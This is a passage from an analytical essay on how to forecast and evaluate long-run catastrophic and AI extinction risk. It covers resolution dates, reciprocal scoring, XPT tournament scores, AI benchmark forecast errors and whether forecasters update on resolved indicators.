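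Samotsvety's ten-year forecasts will not fully resolve until 2034, and even then each row will provide only one result. Services that forecast nearer events can build a record faster. Samotsvety considered what its own estimates implied for one such service, Sentinel, which began publishing weekly round-ups of global risks in 2024. Tetlock reports that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as other participants were 80 days ahead, which gives some reason to expect skill at this range. But a good score on ordinary weekly questions is only indirect evidence that a service would recognise the start of a catastrophe. Readers also have to remember that five alarming items about one crisis may all come from the same event.

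Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* describes a product that Good Judgment sells to businesses. The company groups related political, economic, financial and security questions into clusters, then combines superforecasters' probabilities on them into an overall forecast with early warnings. This is the company's own account of its product. Combining the probabilities is the hard part, because someone has to decide how each one bears on the larger question. Without that decision, the average of a 30% chance of a naval clash and a 60% chance of higher bond yields is meaningless.

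Intelligence agencies have long done similar work, which they call indications and warning. Analysts list in advance the steps a country would probably take before an attack, such as calling up reservists or moving ammunition forward, then watch for them. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Israeli intelligence saw many such steps but mostly explained the Egyptian ones as an exercise. An exercise could explain the troops, ammunition and bridging equipment all at once, so together they were weaker evidence of an attack than their number suggested. Two days before the attack, the Soviet Union began evacuating its advisers' families from Egypt and Syria. An exercise would not easily explain the evacuation, so it was much stronger evidence of an attack than more tanks would have been.

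The Soviet Union ran a programme called RYaN to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. From 1981, it had KGB officers abroad look for signs such as lights burning late in government buildings and unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that Moscow had asked for alarming reports, so his colleagues sent them without believing them. Moscow therefore accumulated warnings that seemed separate but that its own instructions had helped to produce.

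Famous failures like these are a biased sample of the agencies' record. When a warning leads a country to mobilise and the attacker backs down, the warning can look like a false alarm. In May 1973 Israel mobilised at considerable expense for an Egyptian attack that did not come, and that experience made its leaders more reluctant to act on the signs in October.

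## How do resolution dates decide whether forecasters can learn?

The warning signs before the October 1973 attack on Israel became clearer as the attack approached, when there was less time to act on them. Question writers face the same tradeoff when they choose a resolution date for an indicator question. A later answer is usually more informative, because more of the events that lead towards or away from U have already happened, but it leaves people less time to use it.

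VOI measures how much a question's answer would tell forecasters, but not how soon they would get it. A question about whether humans still exist on 30 December 2099 would score close to the maximum because it would settle almost everything about extinction before 2100, but the answer would come too late for anyone to act on. Organisers who rank questions by VOI alone will tend to choose ones that resolve late.

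Early resolution dates also help a forecaster find out how good she is. If she answers a new question that resolves each year from 2027 through 2050, she will have 24 results by the end, compared with one if she answers only a question about 2050. In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call rapid feedback a prerequisite for learning. They also cite earlier research in which people made bolder, more theory-driven forecasts when feedback was a long way off.

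### Are later questions more informative?

McCaslin and colleagues compared the ratings in their conditional trees study by resolution date. The concerned experts rated questions for 2050 and 2070, and one for 2040, at 5.9% of the maximum value of information (VOI) on average, against 0.63% for questions resolving by 2030 (p = .043). They thought a yes was about equally likely in the two groups, at 44% and 42%, but expected a yes to a later question to multiply their forecasts by 1.8 on average, compared with 1.2 for an earlier question. The superforecasters' ratings were almost the same for both groups, at 1.5% for the later questions and 1.2% for the earlier ones.

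The experts' result holds if the researchers drop any one question or respondent. But the two questions for 2070 average more than 12%, while the three for 2050 average less than 1.5%. Without the 2070 questions, the later questions average about 2%. Both 2070 questions concern alignment, the subject these experts cared about most, so their scores may reflect the subject as much as the date. Separating the effects of subject and date would require the same question for both 2030 and 2070, and the main survey had no such pair.

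The experts' top question resolves yes if no aligned AGI exists by 2070, which would be true if AI had already killed everyone. For an expert who thinks extinction could come before 2070, U is therefore one way the question could resolve yes. That may be one reason the question scores well, and it makes the question a poor warning of U.

The superforecasters' ratings don't support later dates. Their average for the later questions depends on the question about a million deaths, and that question's score comes largely from one person's rating. The other five later questions average 0.6%, half the figure for 2030.

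### Why the preset dates failed

FRI's interviewers first asked everyone about 2030, 2050 and 2070, to match the dates in the XPT. They quickly found that these years were a poor choice for people who expected advanced AI soon.

An interviewee might put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 20%, with 15 of those 20 percentage points falling before 2050. If humanity is still alive in 2050, her forecast drops to 5/85, or just under 6%, before she looks at any indicator. A question that resolves in 2050 can help her estimate only the small risk that remains, so the signs she needs would have to appear much earlier.

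The interviewers therefore started asking people to choose their own years. Some of the questions now have dates of 2026 or 2027, including one about whether AI systems write review articles and commercial apps by themselves. Personal dates make a tree more useful to the person who drew it but harder to compare with other people's. The question-writers did not always keep the early dates. One expert named a change in training methods as a sign to look for by 2027, but the written rule sets the deadline at 2030.

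### When waiting loses information

A forecaster can lose information by choosing a later resolution date, even if she can wait for the answer. Suppose she thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. She puts the risk of extinction at 30% in the fast world and 2% in the slow one, so her P(U) is 16%. The indicator is whether AI crosses some threshold of ability. In the fast world, the chance of this is 70% by the end of 2027 and 95% by the end of 2030. In the slow world, the chances are 10% and 50%. The table also includes a question for 2035, when the chances are 99% in the fast world and 90% in the slow one.

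| Does AI cross the threshold? | Chance of a yes | Forecast after a yes | Forecast after a no | POM VOI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2027 | 40% | 26.5% | 9.0% | 6.1% |
| By 2030 | 72.5% | 20.3% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| By 2035 | 94.5% | 16.7% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

In 2027, a yes is seven times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one. By 2030 it is less than twice as likely, because the slow world has had more time to produce a yes. A no in 2030 is stronger evidence than a no in 2027, but she is less likely to get one.

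A different threshold could reverse the order. If the chances were 20% and 1% by 2027 and 70% and 10% by 2030, the 2027 question would be worth only 1.4% and the 2030 question 6.1%. A good resolution date is one at which the rival views predict clearly different answers. FRI's discarded question about the size of training runs by 2030 probably didn't have such a date.

### Several dates, or no date at all

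The forecaster can ask about both 2027 and 2030, and the pair is worth 7.6% of the maximum, more than either question alone. With only the 2030 question, any yes moves her forecast to 20.3%. With both, her forecast moves to 26.5% if AI crosses the threshold by 2027 and to 12.8% if it crosses in the following three years. A crossing in 2029 would therefore raise her forecast from the 9% she held after seeing no crossing by 2027, but leave it below her initial 16%.

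Asking the same question for several dates takes more of a forecaster's time, and she should not treat each resolution as fresh evidence, because a threshold that AI crossed in 2027 will still count as crossed in 2030. But using several dates reduces the harm from choosing one badly, and the earliest dates give her some feedback soon.

With enough resolution dates, the question becomes when something will happen. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues suggest this format for nuclear war in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024). A forecaster first says whether anyone will ever use a nuclear weapon in combat. If she thinks so, she gives the dates by which the chance that it has happened reaches 25%, 50%, 75% and 99%. She can express a very small risk for the next few years by choosing distant dates, which is easier than deciding between 0.1%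 and 0.01%.

A question about timing may stay open for decades, so organisers need to turn forecasters' dates into yearly probabilities and score those. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether a forecaster is learning. For example, a forecaster who believes in a constant risk of about 13% a year will always put her median date five years away, which can look as though she is ignoring the evidence. She would give only a 25% chance to ten years passing without the event, so if that happens, she should doubt the 13% figure, though it would not be refuted.

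### Forecasting a later forecast

Organisers can also keep the distant question and resolve it early using someone's opinion. In 2026 they might ask forecasters what probability a chosen panel will assign in 2031 to U. A forecaster should not expect her own probability to rise or fall on average, so if she trusts the panel as she would trust her own later judgement, her expected value for its answer should equal her forecast today.

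The blogger Scott Alexander describes a chain of such questions in *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021). Few people would lock up their money for eighty years to bet on whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. Instead, a market opened in 2095 could pay out on the true answer, a market opened in 2090 could pay out on the 2095 market's price, and so on back to the present, so that nobody waits more than five years.

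Alexander wonders whether this adds anything to an ordinary market, where traders can sell whenever they like. He thinks it might, because short steps can increase the return on a small disagreement with the price. A trader who thinks a price of 50% should be 52% can expect a return of only 4% after five years. If she could bet on which five-point range the later price will fall in, she might double her money. He is unsure about the details and suggests that traders could get the same effect by borrowing to make larger bets.

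The chain would not work for extinction, because nobody could collect on a "yes" contract. A trader in 2095 who cares only about money should therefore pay nothing for one. A trader in 2090 can foresee this and should also pay nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier trader back to today.

A panel of sincere forecasters avoids this problem, but the arithmetic needs an extra term:

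P(U) = P(U before 2031) + P(no U before 2031) × expected forecast in 2031

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 10%, with 2 of those percentage points before 2031. If humanity survives to 2031, she should expect a panel of forecasters then to put the remaining risk at about 8.2% on average, since 2% + 98% × 8.2% is about 10%. Organisers can score her 8.2% against the panel's forecast, but they can never show that her 2% was too low, because an extinction before 2031 would leave no one to score it.

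### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring, which FRI used in the XPT for dates after 2030, lets organisers score forecasts without waiting for questions to resolve. They pay each forecaster according to how close she comes to the median of a separate team of skilled forecasters. If she expects that team to try hard to find the truth, she should predict that their median will match her own best estimate.

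Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each could say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If the prize depends only on agreement, all three could settle on zero and nobody would gain by changing her answer. Agreement on zero or 100 million is no longer stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the serious modelling, because the others then have to match her answer.

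Their formal model gives each forecaster this payoff:

payoff = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f is her forecast, θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, and C(e) is the cost of her effort. The weight α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize. Organisers cannot reward closeness to θ because nobody can observe it, but they can raise π. In the model, everyone's information is unbiased and nobody has a prior view, so her best estimate of θ is also her best estimate of f̄. She therefore reports that estimate honestly, and a larger prize makes her work harder on it.

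Forecasters of existential risk often share prior views. Suppose the last published median was 1%, and a forecaster has moved to 3% because of evidence that she thinks most others have missed. If she expects the other team to say 2%, the prize rewards her for saying 2%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding her evidence, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Large teams help when the evidence is an overlooked article, but less when it is an unusual argument, which the other team may find and reject.

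They list two other dangers. A forecaster may adjust her forecast because she expects the other team to be biased, which is why they want forecasters with strong records. She may also agree on an answer in advance with a friend on the other team, so organisers should keep members anonymous or use more than two teams.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues ran an experiment in June 2021 with 1,284 online participants. Each answered ten questions that would resolve in less than four weeks, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups offered prizes for accuracy, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. The median participant's error was below the lottery group's average by 0.53 standard deviations in the accuracy group, 0.52 in the matching group and 0.34 in the lottery group itself. On a second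 measure, covering each person's full range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group (p = .03).

So predicting a good panel's forecasts can be almost as effective as predicting the facts, at least over a few weeks. But the participants were trying to match people with a record of accuracy on this kind of question, and no panel has such a record on extinction.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many American lives eleven COVID-19 policies and two combinations of policies would save. No one could ever check the estimates, because they concerned what would have happened if the government had acted immediately. The teams gave similar estimates, and their order looked roughly right to Alexander when he compared them with what he considered the best published study. He added that a close match would not impress him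 too much, since the forecasters could have copied that study.

### Does this measure anything but opinion?

The obvious objection to both methods is that they reward people for knowing what others think. In the XPT, superforecasters and AI experts gave very different forecasts of AI-caused extinction. A participant could have predicted both groups' medians perfectly without knowing which was closer to the truth, and the highest-scoring answer under reciprocal scoring would have depended on which group she had to match.

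Karger and colleagues call such measures a "silver standard" because they are imperfect. They would trust the measures only where these make forecasts less erratic or less biased, or help predict facts that can be checked later. They propose pairing every long-run question with one about the other team's answer, then testing whether one year's predictions of the other team's answers also predict the next year's better-informed forecasts. They conjectured that these predictions would lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary forecasts as the horizon grows, because forecasters know the predictions will be scored soon.

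Their reply is convincing for questions a year or two ahead, where organisers can run the check. For questions about 2100, they would have to assume that a method that works over weeks also works over decades. Forecasting a panel's later view has an advantage over reciprocal scoring because the panel will have seen five more years of events, whereas two teams under reciprocal scoring can agree the same afternoon and both be wrong.

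### What happened after 25 years

There is little direct evidence about how accurate forecasts are over decades. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a search through past forecasting exercises that made predictions at least ten years ahead. The search produced little of value, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague to score.

Tetlock and colleagues had a better set of forecasts from Tetlock's earlier research. He had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions. By 2022 the researchers could score all of these forecasts.

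The table gives average Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The "base rate" column shows the score a forecaster would get by assigning every case the actual frequency of such changes, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and distance | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
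| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The proliferation experts did better than non-experts. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Experts on borders did no better than non-experts. The border forecasters' errors were about a third smaller than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth smaller at 25.

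Accuracy therefore depends on the subject as well as on how far ahead the forecast looks. The political scientist Paul Poast makes a similar point in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, a commentary on the study. He observes that it is fairly easy to predict what a person will do tomorrow, and also plausible to predict that the continents will one day rejoin.

The 25-year result for nuclear status is less impressive than it looks. It rests on five changes in countries' status, four of which happened within ten years of the forecast. The exception was North Korea's 2006 test, which the 1988 group had to foresee 18 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues also say that they chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and that the period was calm. They accept in a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), that how impressive a score is depends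 on how hard the task was.

The participants spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points. They were told to round down to zero if they thought a probability was closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. On that scale, the XPT's median superforecaster and median AI expert would both have answered zero for extinction caused by AI.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation experts' averages were 5% within 10 years, 11% within 25, 29% within 50 and 40% within 100. The other participants said 13%, 18%, 30% and 42%. These ladders allow a check that does not have to wait until 2097. If the risk in each decade is f, the risk over a century is

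1 − (1 − f)¹⁰

A constant 5% risk per decade comes to 40% over a century, which matches the experts' forecast. A constant 13% risk comes to 75%, well above the non-experts' forecast of 42%. The non-experts may have expected the world to become safer, but on the study's other questions people tended to raise their forecasts too little as the period lengthened.

No one had used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the experts scored better over the first 25 years. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the non-experts, because they had considered it less likely. Their better record also does little to help us choose a forecast for 2097, since the two groups almost agree about that date.

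## Have forecasters learned from the indicators that have already resolved?

Tetlock had to wait 25 years to finish scoring his forecasts about nuclear-armed states, but the XPT produced its first results in less than three. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions, on subjects including AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons, had resolved, and FRI published the scores that September. The scores show who was right about the near future, but researchers know much less about whether being wrong changed anyone's forecast of extinction.

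### The first XPT scores

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest surprises in AI. It scored forecasts of AI performance on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). It also scored forecasts of when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

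| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | – |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The last column can be read as likelihood ratios favoring the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters'. The four results are not independent, because they all reflect language models improving faster than nearly everyone expected. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence for the experts. It seems safer to treat the results as one or two surprises, with a combined ratio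 between 3 and 10.

If the onlooker had trusted the two groups equally, she would have put the probability of extinction caused by AI at about 1.7%, midway between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. A ratio of 3 raises her estimate to 2.3%. A ratio of 65 raises it only to just under 3%, because it can't exceed the experts' own estimate. The calculation also assumes that people who were right about benchmarks are more likely to be right about extinction.

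Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

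The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Perhaps specialists tend to expect more progress in their own field. If so, insight explains less of the AI experts' better scores than the table suggests.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

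But the typical participant also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. FRI points out that many of the questions favored these rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

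### Why was accuracy unrelated to views on risk?

FRI divided the participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their forecasts of catastrophe and extinction by 2100. The most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate. For every long-run risk FRI checked, the correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their forecasts was close to zero.

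In the XPT, people worried about existential risk forecast the near future about as well as anyone else. This weakens the common argument that the worried experts are poor forecasters who have talked each other into a panic. It also weakens the argument for deferring to the superforecasters' low numbers because of their record. That record is real, but results within the XPT gave no reason to prefer the lower estimates.

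The null result would be stronger evidence that short-run skill is unrelated to long-run judgement if the participants had differed more in accuracy. They were all fairly good, and their accuracy barely differed, so any correlation with it would be hard to detect. A comparison of height and basketball skill within a professional team would have the same problem.

Luck also blurs the scores. Suppose the true correlation between lasting skill and worry is 0.3, and only a fifth of the variation in people's scores on 38 questions reflects lasting skill. The correlation that FRI would then expect to see is

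0.3 × √0.2 ≈ 0.13

With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations up to about 0.15 in either direction, so FRI could easily have missed a real relationship of this size. The fifth is invented, but nobody knows the true figure.

The total score also combines different subjects. Someone who expects all technology to advance quickly would have scored well on AI and badly on hydrogen, and the two would partly cancel out. For AI risk, the more relevant test is whether people who did well on the AI questions are more worried. Four closely related benchmarks can hardly settle that, but the AI experts as a group did better on them and worry more, which is some evidence that the answer is yes.

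The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, so the superforecasters would earn almost no credit for being right.

### AI forecasts since the tournament

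Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the XPT. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Todd (2026) scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He made some of his forecasts as a member of FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the general public. Superforecasters also take part.

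| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Passed by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
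| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who assumed that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

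*AI 2027*, a scenario many readers considered extreme, has been more accurate than most of the moderate forecasts. Todd cites an estimate from the AI Futures blog that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace the scenario predicted. He adds that the largest AI company's revenue was about $65 billion a year in September 2026, above the predicted $38 billion.

Forecasters' biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million. Their median answer was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published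 an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

Forecasters had been moving in the right direction. A 60% chance over 15 years is about 6% a year if the chance is constant. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of a solution that year, which is closer to 10% a year given the months that remained. The comparison is rough because different people were answering slightly different questions, but it suggests that forecasters were learning, if slowly.

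Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a model's score doubles in each period, a rise from 10% to 20% takes as long as a rise from 2% to 4%, so someone who expects 10% to become 12% will forecast much too low. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

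That is probably the clearest account of a forecaster learning from resolved AI indicators, though it is one person's report on himself. His lessons were about forecasting benchmarks and revenue. He and most others had correctly expected little visible effect on GDP or employment by now, so a forecaster who cared mainly about AI's effects on the wider economy had much less to revise.

Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to break down, while noting that some experts see no problem. Those experts have a point, since a forecaster can be well calibrated across many subjects and still miss ten AI questions in a row if one unexpected change in the speed of progress affects all ten. But this excuse gets weaker each year, because forecasters knew after the XPT results that they had underestimated the speed of progress and could have avoided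 repeating the error.

### Do experts change their minds when they said they would?

A surprising benchmark result need not change a forecast of extinction. To judge whether a forecaster updated by the right amount, a researcher needs to know beforehand how much the forecaster thought the result should change the forecast. Tetlock ran a test of this kind decades before FRI existed and described it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

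Tetlock asked specialists in politics how confident they were in their own view of a country or region, compared with the most influential rival view. They then estimated how likely some future event was if their own view was right, and how likely it was if the rival view was right. Those estimates determine a likelihood ratio, so once the outcome was known, Bayes' rule gave the confidence each expert should have. Tetlock then asked the experts how confident they actually were.

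For example, say an expert is 70% confident in her view. She gives the event an 80% chance if she is right and a 30% chance if her rivals are. If it does not happen, her odds become

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.7) = 0.67

and her confidence should fall to 40%. An expert who drops only to 65% has made a sixth of the change that her own numbers demanded.

Tetlock found that experts whose predictions came true raised their confidence about as much as they should have, but those whose predictions failed lowered theirs much less than their earlier statements implied they would. The people he called hedgehogs, who explain most events by one big idea, resisted changing their minds more than foxes, who draw on many. Experts also tended to remember their old forecasts as closer to the outcome than they had been, which made the surprise seem smaller.

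Tetlock catalogued the reasons the experts gave. Some said that the conditions for their forecast had never held, or that an outside shock had interfered. Others said that the event had almost happened, as when the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev nearly succeeded in 1991, or that it would still happen. A few said that politics is unpredictable or that improbable things sometimes happen. Some said they had made the right mistake, because it had been safer to overrate the Soviet Union than to underrate it.

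Any of these may be true in a particular case, but they are suspicious because experts used them mostly when their forecasts were wrong. An expert whose forecast was right because a coup narrowly failed had just as much reason to say that she was nearly wrong, but few experts in that position said so.

Both sides of the AI debate could easily use the same defences. A sceptic can say that exam scores were never the kind of ability that worried anyone, and someone who expected disaster by a certain year can say that it is merely late. Writing down P(U|c) in advance makes these defences harder to use but not impossible, because a question's wording can fail to capture what forecasters had in mind, and then the complaint about conditions is fair.

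The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, in which the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The question stayed open because it covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models. A forecaster who had promised to update if the question resolved yes should not have waited for that resolution to take the suspension into account.

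### A test for too much or too little movement

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that needs no promises in advance, only a record of someone's forecasts over time. They set it out in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). It compares two quantities. The first is how much the forecast p has moved, adding up the squares of the changes:

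movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …

The second is how much less uncertain the forecaster has become. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%:

uncertainty reduction = p₀(1 − p₀) − p(1 − p), where p is now the latest forecast

For someone who updates rationally, the two are equal on average. This follows from the rule that expected rises and falls cancel out. Take Carlsmith's forecaster at 42%, who has an 80% chance of rising to 50% and a 20% chance of falling to 10%. Her expected movement is

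0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32² = 0.0256

Her uncertainty starts at 0.42 × 0.58, or 0.2436. Afterwards it will be 0.25 or 0.09, which averages 0.218. The difference is again 0.0256.

If a large set of forecasts shows more movement than uncertainty reduction, the forecasters are overreacting to news or adding noise. For example, someone who goes from 20% to 30% and back has a total movement of 0.02 (0.1² + 0.1²) but is no less uncertain than before. If the forecasts show less movement than uncertainty reduction, the forecasters are becoming more certain on too little evidence. Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to individuals in a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found too much movement.

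Tetlock's experts updated their beliefs too little, which seems to conflict with the other finding, perhaps because the two describe different situations. His experts were defending theories on which they had built careers, whereas a tournament participant who updates every few days has little at stake except her score and can easily react to headlines that don't matter.

The test works poorly for extinction forecasts. A sceptic who ignores all the evidence and says 1% every year passes, because her forecasts show no movement and no reduction in uncertainty. A forecaster who rises from 0.1% to 1% becomes more uncertain, so her record on its own looks like overreaction, even though a rational person at 0.1% could have up to a one-in-ten chance of making that climb. The test can only judge averages over many forecasts on different subjects, but everyone who forecasts AI extinction is reacting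 to the same few years of news. Tetlock's method suits indicator questions better because each promised update gives us something specific to check.

### Which cruxes have resolved?

In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked sceptics and concerned participants how they would change their forecasts in response to each of 33 possible events. Most of the questions run until the end of 2030, including the one about METR, which was the best shared crux. Nobody seems to have published a list of which questions have resolved, or asked the 22 participants what they think now.

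Even a careful tally of resolved indicators would mislead at this stage, because a question of the form "will this happen by 2030?" can resolve yes at any time but no only at the deadline. If 20 such questions each have a 30% chance of a yes, spread evenly over the period, then halfway through about three will have resolved, all of them yes. The roughly 14 that will end as noes will still be open. If the events are alarming, a forecaster who updates on every early yes but waits for the deadline to count any no will become too worried. She should also lower her forecast a little each year to account for the events that have not happened.

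AI's results in mathematics are the most striking capability gains since the project ended, but they were never likely to settle the argument. Rosenberg and colleagues reported that progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux, and that sceptics would be moved more by real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. A sceptic could therefore see AI solve a Millennium problem and barely change her forecast, just as she had said she would. That small update could still be a mistake. If she had given the event a very small chance, the solution is also evidence that she underestimated the pace of AI progress in general, which she may not have considered when answering a question about one event.

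There is a better record of how forecasters said they would update on biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated how language models might affect the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if models had gained several abilities, including matching a top-performing team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

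Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, and AI had probably gained another of the listed abilities.

No published survey seems to have gone back to the experts to see whether they then raised their estimates fivefold. In a later FRI survey, 77 separately recruited forecasters and experts put the chance of a comparable outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, the same as the old baseline. They answered after August 2025, when the o3 result was public.

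This looks like a failure to update, but there are other possible explanations. The 1.5% estimate was conditional on models having several abilities at once, and they may have had only some of them. The later group might have given a lower conditional figure if asked. The two outbreak definitions also differ, since the later one included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. At most, the comparison is a reason to doubt that forecasters automatically update their risk estimates when indicators resolve.

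### Asking the same people again

The survey of 77 people did include a second round, which comes closest to measuring how a surprise changes a risk forecast. FRI attached the survey to a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use language models, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards.

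The language models made no measurable difference. Of the group with models, 5.2% completed all three central tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without. The median forecaster had expected 27% with models and 12% without. Superforecasters came closest, at 16% and 8%, and virologists were furthest away, at 40% and 30%.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the results and gave new forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

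Most forecasters who changed their estimates moved them in the direction the evidence pointed, but it is harder to say whether they moved them far enough. When Parry and colleagues asked about an imagined repeat of the trial in 2026, the median forecast was 0.7% if a quarter of the group with models succeeded and 0.3% if only one in twenty did. By those figures, someone who expected roughly the first result and got the second should have cut their estimate by more than half, but the actual median fell by a third. This only hints at under-reaction, because it compares medians and the imagined trial used newer models.

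FRI had asked participants beforehand how different results would change their risk estimates, so it may have the data to check whether each person updated as they said they would. The published summary doesn't make that comparison. Participants also saw one another's forecasts before the second round, which may partly explain why their estimates moved closer together.

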